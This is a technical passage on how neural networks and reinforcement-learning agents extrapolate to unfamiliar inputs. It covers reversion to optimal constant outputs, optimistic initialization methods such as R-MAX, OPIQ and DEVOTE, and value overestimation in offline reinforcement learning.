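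Softmax and normalization limit a network's output but don't determine what value it approaches. Hein and colleagues' theorem covers softmax outputs, which go to near certainty in one class rather than to the class frequencies. Ziomek and colleagues prove that one *layer norm*, a common type of normalization layer, keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network bounded for every input, though the bound need not be near the average label. Without a layer norm, the average output grows without limit for some training sets.

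A bounded output can still be a better guess than an unbounded one. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on large ones. Networks with a layer norm, which bounds the output, explained 50% of the variance in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for networks without one. On small proteins, both explained about 60%.

Normalization isn't necessary for the return to a constant either, since Kang and colleagues saw the same trends in networks without it. Their squared-error networks could also output any number. The main remaining difference is how the inputs are far from the training data. Xu and colleagues, like Hein and colleagues, multiply the input by ever larger numbers. Kang and colleagues change an image's content while keeping its pixel values in the normal range.

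One network can show both patterns. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 32 multiplies the output by 32, which would restore a signal that had faded to 1/32 of its original strength. The output for a strange image of normal brightness could therefore be close to the constant, but it would become extreme if the image's pixel values could grow without limit.

### Making the fallback cautious

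A designer who expects outputs to return to the optimal constant solution can choose a loss that makes this solution safe. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task where a program either classifies an image or abstains. The program gets +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained with squared error predicts the reward for each option, and the program picks the option with the highest predicted reward.

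With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The optimal constant solution is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and a program that used only these numbers would always abstain. The network's outputs don't have to reach these values for the program to abstain. If the network correctly predicts +1 for the right class on familiar images, that prediction falls below 0 once it has moved 22% of the way to −3.5.

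The caution depends on the rewards and on the class frequencies. If one class made up 90% of the training data, always naming it would give an average reward of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The network would then default to naming that class when shown a strange image.

Kang and colleagues compared this program with a standard classifier on four of the image datasets. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward-predicting program abstained more often and outscored the classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. It came fairly close to an ideal program that abstained whenever its confidence fell below the best threshold, which Kang and colleagues computed using the unfamiliar test data. The comparison shows that the fallback matters, but the standard classifier was a weak baseline because nothing in its training favored abstaining.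 Kang and colleagues think better methods of abstaining probably exist.

Designers can also directly reduce a classifier's confidence far from its training data. Hein and colleagues train a classifier to give all classes equal probability on images of random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, in ReLU networks, the probability of this class dominates the others far from the data.

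In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that the fallback of a finetuned language model is the best single guess for only the *unfamiliar* finetuning examples, the ones that require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. In one test, they finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its predictions came to half B and half C.

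Rewards shifted the fallback in the same way. In a second test, a correct answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four answers earned −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining earned −3 and increasingly abstained when abstaining earned 0.

### A model whose default the designer sets

In a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that also predicts a number for each input, the designer can set the default directly. The designer supplies a prior mean m(x), the prediction before any data arrive, and a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values at two inputs go together. *A Framework for Nonstationary Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Parameters* (2025) gives the prediction after training as

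m(x) + k(x, X) (k(X, X) + D)⁻¹ (Y − m(X))

where D accounts for noise in the labels. The second term corrects the prior mean, and it vanishes when x has no connection to any training input.

Suppose the model has one noiseless observation, a value of 6, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. With a prior mean of 2, the prediction at distance d from the observation is 2 + 4 exp(−d²/2). That is 4.43 at a distance of 1, 2.54 at 2 and 2.04 at 3. At a distance of 3, a prior mean of 10 would give 9.96, and a prior mean of −10 would give −9.82. The designer can thus make the model optimistic or pessimistic far from the data by changing the prior mean, and the kernel determines how quickly predictions approach that mean. The model also outputs a standard deviation, which rises toward its prior level as distance from the data increases.

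Designers often leave the prior mean at its default. According to scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes*, that library sets it to zero unless the user turns on an option that sets it to the average training label. That average is the optimal constant solution for squared error, so with the option on, the model returns far from the training data to the same value that Kang and colleagues saw in neural networks.

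The formula for infinitely wide networks at the start of this section is the Gaussian process formula with a prior mean of zero and no noise. The network's output still doesn't have to return to zero far from the training data, because its kernel need not fade with distance. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023) explains that predictions usually return to a fixed mean because the kernel is *stationary*, meaning it depends only on the difference between two inputs. The kernel of a plain ReLU network isn't stationary and grows with the size of the input.

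Radial basis function networks behave more like the example above. Their outputs are sums of bumps that are centered on the training inputs and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that such a classifier gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K when the input is far enough from all the training data.

### Value networks and scorers

Kang, Setlur and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work. Their results do not automatically apply to it, because bootstrapping makes the training targets depend on the network's own outputs. If a value network output the same number c everywhere, its average target would be the average reward plus γc. That target equals c when c is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 5 for an average reward of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9. If the network also output c for untried actions, a greedy agent would choose any familiar action with an estimated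 value above c over an untried one. No experiment here shows that value networks return to this value far from their training data.

The limited evidence suggests that networks continue the trends in their training data when they move beyond it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained value networks on recorded actions of simulated robots, then searched for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. On one dataset, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the largest possible size, while the highest-valued actions averaged 95%, or 94% with layer normalization. On three others, the recorded actions averaged 81% to 84% and the highest-valued ones 98% or 99%. Estimates that rise in a straight line with action size would put the maximum at the edge of the possible range, but so would any other rising curve.

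Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested language-model scorers that judge single answers as correct or incorrect. On unfamiliar questions, the scores drifted toward the labels of the unfamiliar training examples. The researchers did not test reward models trained on comparisons, which have no single optimal constant score because comparisons do not fix the overall level of the scores. If such a model reverted to a constant on unfamiliar responses, their scores would be similar to one another but could be higher or lower than those of familiar responses.

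## Optimistic defaults: treating the untried as the best possible

A designer can make an agent explore by giving every untried action a value that is too high. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with 2,000 problems, each offering ten actions, or *arms*, like the levers of ten slot machines. Each arm's true value is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward is that value plus noise with variance 1. The best arm's true value is about 1.55 on average.

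Suppose every estimate starts at 5, the step size is 0.1 and the agent is greedy. The first arm it tries gives a reward near 0, so that arm's estimate falls to

5 + 0.1 × (0 − 5) = 4.5

The other nine estimates are still 5, so the agent switches to another arm, whose estimate also falls to about 4.5. Only a reward of 5 or more would keep it on the same arm, and such rewards are very rare. After ten steps it has almost certainly tried every arm once. It then returns to the arm that gave the highest first reward. If that arm gives a reward of 1.5 each time, its estimate is 4.65 after the first try and 4.34 after the second, which is below most of the others, so the agent switches again.

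The optimism fades gradually. After n tries, the estimate for an arm worth 0 is about 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 1.55 on the twelfth try. An arm worth 1 takes 19 tries to drop that far, so the agent spends more time on arms that are hard to tell from the best. With a plain average instead of a fixed step size, the first reward would erase the 5, and each arm would be guaranteed only one try.

Sutton and Barto compare this agent with an *ε-greedy* one, which starts its estimates at 0, picks a random arm 10% of the time and otherwise picks the arm with the highest estimate. The optimistic agent does worse at first because it explores more, but it does better later because its exploration decreases over time. The ε-greedy agent can choose the best arm at most 91% of the time, since only a tenth of its random choices land on that arm. An agent that used plain averages, started its estimates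 at 0 and made no random choices found the best arm in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best arm were disappointing and it never tried that arm again.

Sutton and Barto regard optimistic starting values as a simple trick, not a generally useful method, because they encourage exploration only temporarily. If the best arm changes after the agent has settled, these values no longer prompt it to try the others. Sutton and Barto write that "the beginning of time occurs only once," so a method shouldn't depend on it too much.

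Dey, Ault and Sharon reproduced this weakness on a simulated bridge in *Continual Optimistic Initialization for Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent starts near the middle and receives a reward of 10 at the left end, 30 at the right end and −10 for falling off. On a bridge 15 squares long, an optimistic agent reliably found the better end, while an ε-greedy one had not after 6,000 episodes. But when each move had a 1% chance of slipping, the optimistic agent's results got worse as learning went on. A few unlucky slips can push the estimate for a good move below that of a worse one, and nothing then leads the agent to try the good move again. In another test, a new path and a goal worth 40 appeared after 5,000 episodes, and the optimistic agent never found them.

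Their fix renews the optimism by adding the same constant to every entry in the table whenever the values along the agent's preferred route have settled. The ranking of actions stays the same at first, but only the actions the agent takes lose the added value. Suppose one action has an estimate of 30, another has 12, and the constant is 19. The estimates become 49 and 31. As the agent keeps taking the first action, its estimate sinks back toward 30, and once it falls below 31 the agent tries the second. With this change, the agent found the new goal. Its rewards dipped after each addition because it left a good route to recheck poor ones.

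### How high a starting value must be

Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* that a greedy Q-learning agent ends up near the best policy if its starting values are high enough. The required values can be far above anything the agent could earn.

If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, no discounted total can exceed Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ). Even-Dar and Mansour want an action's estimate to stay at or above Vmax until the agent has tried it T times, where T is large enough to make the estimate reliable. They set the starting value to

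Q₀ = Vmax / β, with β = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T)

where α₁, α₂ and so on are the step sizes. Each update multiplies the weight of the starting value by 1 − α, so β is the weight that remains after T tries. The starting value then still contributes β × Q₀ = Vmax to the estimate, and the rewards, which are never negative, can only add to that.

With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, β is 1/(T + 1). If Vmax is 10 and each action needs 100 tries, the starting value must be 1,010. That value's contribution falls below 0.1 only after about 10,100 tries of the same action. If the first step size is 1, as in a plain average, no starting value is high enough.

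If every state is reachable from every other, then with high probability the agent's policy eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best one, though the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. The policy may stay slightly short of the best because T tries can leave a small error in an estimate, and the agent may never return to an action it has underrated. If the designer makes the margin smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best in every state, the agent does find the best policy.

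Even-Dar and Mansour also propose a version that stays optimistic indefinitely. It adds a promotion to each action's estimate. The promotion grows whenever the agent passes over that action and returns to zero when the agent takes it. The increments shrink over time, so the agent keeps returning to poor actions, but ever more rarely. They prove that this version converges to the best policy itself. In a test with 50 states and two actions in each, it performed about the same as ε-greedy learning with a declining share of random choices.

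### R-MAX and its fictitious state

The R-MAX algorithm comes with a deadline as well as a guarantee. It learns a model of the environment, meaning a table of rewards and of the probabilities of each next state, and plans its actions with that model. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe it in these steps:

1. The model starts with all the real states plus one fictitious state. Every action gives the maximum reward Rmax and leads to the fictitious state, where the agent collects Rmax on every step from then on.
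2. The agent computes the best plan for the next T steps according to this model and follows it.
3. After each action, the agent records the reward and the next state. The observed reward enters the model at once. When the agent has taken an action in some state K times, it marks that pair as known and replaces the jump to the fictitious state with the observed frequencies.
4. The agent computes a new plan and continues.

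An agent with optimistic defaults treats an untried action as leading to the best possible future, and it will plan a route of many steps to a state where it can try one.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent always either earns nearly the best possible reward or has a good chance of learning something new. Suppose for simplicity that the model is exactly right about every known pair. Its only errors are then overestimates, so the modeled value of its best plan is at least as high as the real value of the best policy. The plan's real reward can differ from its modeled reward only if the agent reaches an unknown pair. If the chance of this within T steps is p, the real average reward falls short of the modeled one by at most p × Rmax.

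For example, suppose the best policy's actual reward averages 6 per step and Rmax is 10. If p is 5%, the agent's actual reward averages at least 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. If p is large, the average may be much lower, but the agent will soon reach an unknown pair. This can happen only a limited number of times, because each pair becomes known after K tries. The agent doesn't have to determine which case applies.

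The number of steps needed for near-optimal reward is *polynomial*: it grows as a fixed power of the number of states, the number of actions, the planning length T and the required precision, and not exponentially. It can still be enormous. The main term in the formula for K is

(4 × N × T × Rmax / ε)³

where N is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With ten states, a planning length of 10, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the agent needs 64 billion tries of each action in each state before it may treat the pair as known. This is a worst-case figure from a proof, but it shows how little "polynomial" promises about practice.

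Brafman and Tennenholtz prove all this for games against an opponent, which include ordinary environments as the special case where the opponent has only one move. The agent must recognize each state and know Rmax in advance. They suspect that the agent could start with an estimate of Rmax and raise it whenever it meets a larger reward, but they do not prove this. They also expect the result to matter mainly where every state can be reached from every other, because an agent that must try every action will also try those it cannot undo.

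### Q-learning with a shrinking bonus

An agent can get a similar guarantee without storing a model. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) consider tasks with episodes of H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 on each step, so an agent can earn at most H per episode.

An older example, the *combination lock*, shows why a starting value of 0 can fail badly. In each of the first H/2 steps, only one of A actions is right. An agent that gets all of them right can then collect a reward of 1 on each remaining step, but a single mistake means a total of zero. If the agent's table starts at zero, its estimates stay there and give it no guidance until it opens the lock by luck. With ten actions and 20 steps, random choices open the lock on average once in ten billion episodes.

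The method of Jin and colleagues starts every estimate at H instead. The agent is greedy, and the t-th update of a state-action pair uses the target

reward + value of the next state + c√(H³ι/t)

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem. The last term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the pair more often. The step size is (H + 1)/(H + t), which is 1 on the first try, so the first update wipes out the starting value and the bonus takes over. The starting value makes the agent try an action once, and the bonus keeps the estimate optimistic until the agent has enough evidence. The method never lets the value of a state exceed H.

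This step size also gives the most recent updates most of the weight. Early updates used very inflated values for the next state, and a plain average would count them as much as later ones. Jin and colleagues found this step size crucial for avoiding a loss that grows exponentially with H.

They measure performance by *regret*, the total expected reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. In the table, S is the number of states and T is now the total number of steps. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

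| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Q-learning from 0 with ε-greedy choice, on the lock | At least the smaller of T and A^(H/2) |
| Q-learning from H with the bonus above | At most √(H⁴SAT) |
| Q-learning from H with a bonus that adapts to the noise | At most √(H³SAT) |
| Best methods that store a model | At most √(H²SAT) |
| Any method, on the hardest tasks | At least √(H²SAT) |

Because regret grows with the square root of T, an agent that runs 100 times as long loses only ten times as much reward in total, and a tenth as much per step. With the better of the two bonuses, regret is within a factor of √H of the lowest that any method can achieve. Storing Q-values instead of a full model also saves memory. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps, a table of Q-values has 200,000 entries, while a full model has 200 million.

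The bonus can dominate learning for a long time. With H = 10, ι ≈ 20 and c = 1, it is about 141 after the first try, although the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 10. It falls to 1 only after about 20,000 tries.

### The price of optimism

All of these methods require an upper limit on the rewards, and if the limit is too low, they no longer ensure that the agent tries untested actions. If corridor A in the earlier example gave a reward of 12, an agent with a default of 10 for corridor C would never enter C.

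*Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) avoids this problem by rescaling the rewards. The method divides every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward the agent receives, then subtracts 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, it subtracts 0.01 per step, which adds up to 1 over an endless run after discounting. Zero on the new scale then equals one reward of the first size on the old scale, so the designer can leave the starting values at zero. This optimism is mild, since the agent expects that reward once in total, not on every step. It can also fail, because zero is no longer optimistic if the first reward is 1 and a later one is 1,000.

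The subtraction would bias the agent toward ending episodes early, so Machado and colleagues add a penalty at the end of each episode equal to what the agent would have lost over the remaining steps.

Machado and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, with 30 runs for each setting. In Freeway, the agent steers a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Random moves rarely get the chicken across because the agent has 18 actions to choose from. The optimistic agent learned to score sooner than the ordinary one. In Private Eye, the agent must travel through many screens and avoid enemies that reduce its score. They described the optimistic agent as "much more reckless" in this game because it took much longer to learn that a state was bad.

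Optimistic exploration also takes longer as the number of states grows. The agent with ten arms needed about 12 tries to rule out an average arm. At the same rate, a million state-action pairs would take about 12 million steps, even if the agent could go straight to any of them. It would spend most of that time on options that turn out to be poor. A neural network could shorten the search by applying what it learns in one state to similar ones, but this would also erase the optimistic values of options the agent hasn't tried.

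### Why high outputs do not last in a network

A designer can set a network's initial outputs high just by raising the bias in the last layer, but training on the actions the agent takes also changes the values of actions it has not taken.

The small network from the previous section, f(x) = wx + b, shows how much a single reward can change the optimistic values of untried actions. Suppose w starts at 0 and b at 10, so the network outputs an optimistic 10 for every input. The agent tries the action with input 1 and gets a reward of 0. Training lowers w and b by equal amounts until they are −5 and 5. The output for input 1 is now 0, which matches the reward, but the output for the untried input 3 has dropped from 10 to a pessimistic −10, while the output for −1, also untried, is still 10.

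Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, saw the same thing in larger networks. They set the last bias of ten networks to 3 and trained each network on the same few points. The outputs elsewhere moved away from 3 and differed greatly between networks.

Most designers don't try to initialize values optimistically. Common ways of initializing a network give outputs near 0, which is the lowest possible value if no reward is negative. In Rashid and colleagues' example of two actions with rewards of 0.1 and 1, a greedy agent initialized this way forever repeats whichever action it tries first.

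A popular remedy is to add a novelty bonus to the reward each time the agent visits a state it has rarely visited. In this example the bonus makes the problem worse, because only the action the agent has taken receives it, and that action's estimate rises even further above the untried one's.

### Adding a bonus outside the network

The method of Rashid and colleagues, called OPIQ, keeps the optimism separate from the network. It stores a count N(s, a) for each state-action pair and computes

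Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

where C sets the size of the bonus and M how fast it fades. With C at 10 and M at 2, the bonus is 10 for an untried action, 2.5 after one try and 0.1 after nine. The network can output whatever it likes for an untried action, as long as C is large enough to outweigh it. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to bootstrap, so it tries new actions where it stands and also returns to states where some actions remain untried. For values stored in tables, and with M at 1 or more, Rashid and colleagues prove the same √(H⁴SAT) regret bound as for the simpler bonus of Jin and colleagues, even though the table starts at 0.

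They compared OPIQ with other forms of deep Q-learning on three tasks where rewards are rare:

| Method | Chain of 100 states, 20 runs | Maze seen as an image, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus added to the reward | Did not find the goal reliably | Did not find the goal |
| The same, with a high bias in the last layer | Much better than the bonus alone | Did not find the goal |
| The same, with a constant subtracted from every reward | Never found the goal | Did not find the goal |
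| OPIQ | Best results | Found the goal |

The third task was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with scarce rewards. OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time, and scored higher than the other methods, though with only four runs.

A reduced OPIQ that used Q⁺ only for choosing actions found the goal in the maze. The plain novelty bonus, which differed only in not using Q⁺ this way, did not find it. The agent therefore benefits from optimism when it is choosing whether to take an action it has never tried. The novelty bonus on the reward still helped, since OPIQ explored the maze less well without it. That surprised Rashid and colleagues, because the theory calls for this bonus only when rewards or transitions are random.

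Since images almost never recur exactly, Rashid and colleagues counted compressed versions of them, so that similar screens shared a count. They also tested an older method in which a network learns the counts. The method's bonus was supposed to start high everywhere and fall only in states the agent had visited, but it soon disappeared everywhere because the network generalized from visited states to unvisited ones. A learned measure of novelty can thus fail in the same way as an optimistic output. Designers have since used count-like bonuses with language models, whose responses also almost never repeat exactly.

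### Drawing the default at random

An agent can also give an untried option a random value, drawn anew before each episode, instead of a fixed high one. Suppose the value of corridor C is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, and corridor A is known to give a reward of 6. The draw exceeds 6 about 42% of the time, so the agent will probably enter C within a few episodes. The chance that it hasn't entered C after ten episodes is 0.4%. Once it has seen C's reward, the distribution narrows and later draws fall close to that reward.

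*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to whole value functions. Its main example is a diver in an N by N grid. The diver starts at the top left and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. The bottom right cell holds a chest, equally likely to contain treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. The diver can open it only by moving right on every step, and each move right reduces the reward by 0.01/N. At first the diver doesn't know which of two buttons means "right", and the correct button varies from cell to cell.

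Different ways of exploring need very different numbers of episodes:

- An agent that maximizes its expected reward never opens the chest, because the chest is worth 0 on average and the trip costs something.
- An agent that also values immediate information does no better. Once it knows the buttons in the first cell, it has nothing more to learn there and no reason to pay for moving right.
- An agent that makes random choices needs about 2ᴺ episodes, which is more than a quadrillion for a grid of 50 by 50.
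- An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure and moves right wherever it knows how. It learns at least one more button in each episode, so it finishes within N episodes.
- An agent with a randomly drawn value function assumes treasure about half the time, so it can expect to finish within 2N episodes.

Random draws are slower than optimism in this example. Osband and colleagues prefer them because an optimistic value function is often too hard to compute in large problems. The agent can get a random one more easily, by fitting an ordinary value function to a randomly perturbed copy of its data. For value functions stored as tables, they prove a regret bound within a factor of √H of a known lower limit. The two are not strictly comparable, because their bound is an average over a range of plausible environments and the lower limit is for the worst one.

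Perturbing the data makes no difference where there are no data, so designers who use neural networks usually add a different fixed random function to each network in an ensemble. Results have been mixed. Rashid and colleagues found that one such method did poorly in their maze and scored well below OPIQ on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Keeping the uncertainty from collapsing

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) traced such failures to three causes and proposed a method, DEVOTE, with a remedy for each.

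DEVOTE measures novelty with a fixed random function g and a network c that learns to output −g for state-action pairs the agent has visited. The sum g + c is close to zero for familiar pairs and should be far from zero for unfamiliar ones, because c has not been trained on them.

The first problem is that c may cancel g in places the agent has never visited. Designers usually generate g with a random ReLU network, which tends to be nearly linear. If g(x) = 2x and the agent has visited x = 1 and x = 3, a network that learns the line −2x also cancels g at 2 and at 100, and the novelty disappears everywhere. DEVOTE therefore builds g from random waves, which vary at a rate the designer sets and whose values at visited points are little help in predicting distant ones. The sums of waves approximate a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel, so the uncertainty returns as the distance from the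 data grows. In a test with clusters of data points, the uncertainty between clusters collapsed for a plain ensemble and for a method with a random ReLU network, but not for the version with waves.

The second problem arises in bootstrapping. If a single network learns Q-values with g added in, its trainable part is in effect trained on the reward r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a). If γ is 0.9 and g rises from −1 to 2 over a step with no real reward, the random function adds a fake reward of 2.8. DEVOTE uses separate networks to learn the value of real rewards, to cancel g and to estimate how much novelty lies ahead. The agent then explores by maximizing the sum of real value and future novelty.

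The third problem is that the target keeps changing, because places stop being novel once the agent has visited them. Networks that train for a long time can lose the ability to adapt to such changes. In a maze without rewards, more and more of the network's units became inactive until the agent stopped reaching new places. Regularly shifting the weights partway toward new random values prevented this.

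Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DEVOTE with five runs on each of five tasks. On the three tasks without rewards, the score was the share of possible states the agent reached. DEVOTE covered more than every other method in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and it tied with the best on a 50-by-50 version of the diver's grid. The other methods were less consistent. An ensemble with random functions did well in the maze but gained little elsewhere, while a bonus based on prediction errors helped on the grid and with the robot but failed in the maze. The last two tasks, an ant-like robot in a maze and an arm that had to lift and place an object, had rewards that could lead an agent into a dead end, and DEVOTE earned the most reward on both.

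The most useful remedy depended on the task. Resetting the weights helped most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving, and the random waves mattered more for the running robot. On the grid, almost any random function would work, because each cell has its own separate input and the network has few similarities to generalize from. Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no proof that DEVOTE explores efficiently. They tested it on direct measurements such as positions and speeds. DEVOTE assumes that nearby inputs are similar, which they caution may not hold for images.

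### Optimism that nobody planned

Some networks explore well without any of these devices. In *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL*, Dauparas, Tomioka and Hofmann (2018) trained purely greedy deep Q-learning agents on three standard tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-jointed arm. The greedy agents learned as well as ε-greedy ones, and sometimes slightly better.

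Success on the car task depended on the network's design. When the network had no hidden layer, the car never reached the top of the hill. One hidden layer of 128 ReLU units was enough to solve the task, and two layers did slightly better. Random initial weights alone could not explain the success, because cars steered by an untrained network did not reach the goal.

Dauparas and colleagues suggest that these networks were optimistic by accident. In the car and arm tasks all rewards are negative, so an initial output near 0 is too high. If each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, the value of never finishing is −100. As the agent learns that the area around the start is fruitless, a flexible network can lower its outputs there and leave them high elsewhere, while a linear network also lowers them in places the agent has not seen.

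This explanation doesn't cover the pole task, where the greedy agent also learned even though rewards are positive and an output of 0 is pessimistic. Dauparas and colleagues also did not run the obvious test of giving the car a positive reward at the goal and zero elsewhere, which would remove the optimism without changing the rest of the task.

Their finding and that of Rashid and colleagues can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, because how long a high output lasts depends on how widely the network generalizes. The car's state is just two numbers, position and speed, and a network can easily assign different values to distant parts of such a space. The maze images look much alike, so lowering the value of one lowers the values of the others. Initial optimism in a network is therefore unreliable, but it does not always vanish at once. In Rashid and colleagues' own experiments, a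 high initial bias helped considerably on the chain but hardly at all in the maze.

The three tasks are also weak tests of exploration, since a greedy network can solve them on its own. Dey and colleagues tried a network version of their renewed optimism on six standard tasks. It learned faster than three other methods on four of the tasks and about as fast on the other two. Three of the six were versions of the tasks that Dauparas and colleagues used. The bridge is stronger evidence for renewing optimism, because the ordinary optimistic agent failed there.

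## How learning from fixed data overvalues actions it never saw

If an agent that explores overvalues an untried action, it will soon try the action, see the reward, and can correct its estimate. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a robot's logs, and can't try actions to check its estimates, so overestimates remain. They arise even when the designer didn't want an optimistic default.

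In the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward and the next state come from the dataset, but the maximum also covers actions that nobody took in s′. A network extrapolates the values of those actions, and errors in those values can enter the target.

The maximum then favors whichever extrapolated value is most inflated. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the data contain only one of three actions and the network overrates one of the other two, so the maximum selects that one. This happens even if the network's estimates are right on average. Suppose ten unseen actions are each worth 5, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 6.54, and with a hundred unseen actions, the highest averages 7.51.

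An unseen action can get the highest estimate even when it is clearly worse. Suppose the agent knows the exact value of a recorded action, and that value is 2 higher than the true value of every unseen action. With the same errors, the chance that at least one unseen action gets a higher estimate than the recorded one is 21% if there are ten unseen actions and 90% if there are a hundred.

Finally, bootstrapping carries the inflated value back to earlier states. With γ at 0.99, an overestimate shrinks by only 1% per step. The table shows the average overestimate at various distances from the end of a task. In the middle column, only the last state has ten unseen actions of the kind just described, while in the right column every state along the way has them.

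| Steps back | Errors in the last state only | Errors in every state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 96.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 152 |

If no reward exceeds 1, no real value can exceed 100, so an overestimate of 152 is larger than anything the agent could earn. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write this build-up of error as a recursion in which the error for each state-action pair includes γ times the average error for the next pair. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the accumulated error at roughly 1/(1 − γ) times the one-step error, a factor of 100 here.

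The right column assumes that the estimates for unseen actions rise along with the others. In a lookup table, they would keep their starting values and the build-up would stop. In a neural network, they usually rise because all the estimates share the same weights.

### Two agents, one dataset

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range, such as motor forces. One network, the *critic*, estimates Q-values. Another, the *actor*, learns to output the action that the critic rates highest, which replaces the search for a maximum. They trained new agents on three kinds of data without letting them collect any of their own:

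| Dataset | Where the data came from | Result for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything an agent experienced in a million steps of learning, with a lot of random noise in its actions | Much lower returns than the first agent, and very unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The experience of an agent that was learning at the same time, with a little noise | Much lower returns than the first agent in every trial, and diverging estimates |
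| Imitation | A million steps by a trained expert | Soon left the expert's actions and failed to learn, as its estimates rapidly diverged |

The concurrent result is the most surprising because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, so neither a bad algorithm nor bad data can explain why only one did badly. The agents had different starting weights, and only the first chose the actions. When the first agent's critic overrated an action, that agent tried it, and the worse-than-predicted outcome entered the shared data. The second agent's critic overrated other actions, which might never appear in the data.

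Expert data did not help, because a record of good actions contains no evidence that other actions are worse. DDPG did learn two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions. In such small tasks, random actions cover most of what the agent needs to learn.

The error can occur without random noise or a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, where action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first state and every other choice earns 0. The data contain only the best choices, which are action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second. The learner estimates an action's value in a new state by averaging its recorded values in other states. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it correctly values the two recorded choices at 5.26 and 4.74. But each action was recorded in only one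 state, so the learner gives it the same value in the other. It therefore picks action 1 in both states, although that action earns nothing in the second.

### How much of the failure comes from bootstrapping

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. An active agent played, and a passive agent trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The passive agent generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average. Their estimates tended to agree for the actions the active agent usually took and to differ for the others.

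The passive agent's values grew far too high in only about 12 of the games, so overestimation can't be the whole explanation. To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's update targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned well only in the easiest games.

In another test, the researchers copied a trained agent, let the original keep playing without further learning, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy started out as good as the original but quickly got worse. It also got worse when it learned only to predict the total rewards that followed each action, without bootstrapping. Bootstrapping amplifies the error, but a few wrongly ranked actions are enough to make an agent do badly. Once it takes one, it can reach states that the data barely cover, where its estimates are even less accurate.

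More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. More randomness in the active agent's choices helped, since it added actions the data would otherwise lack. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference.

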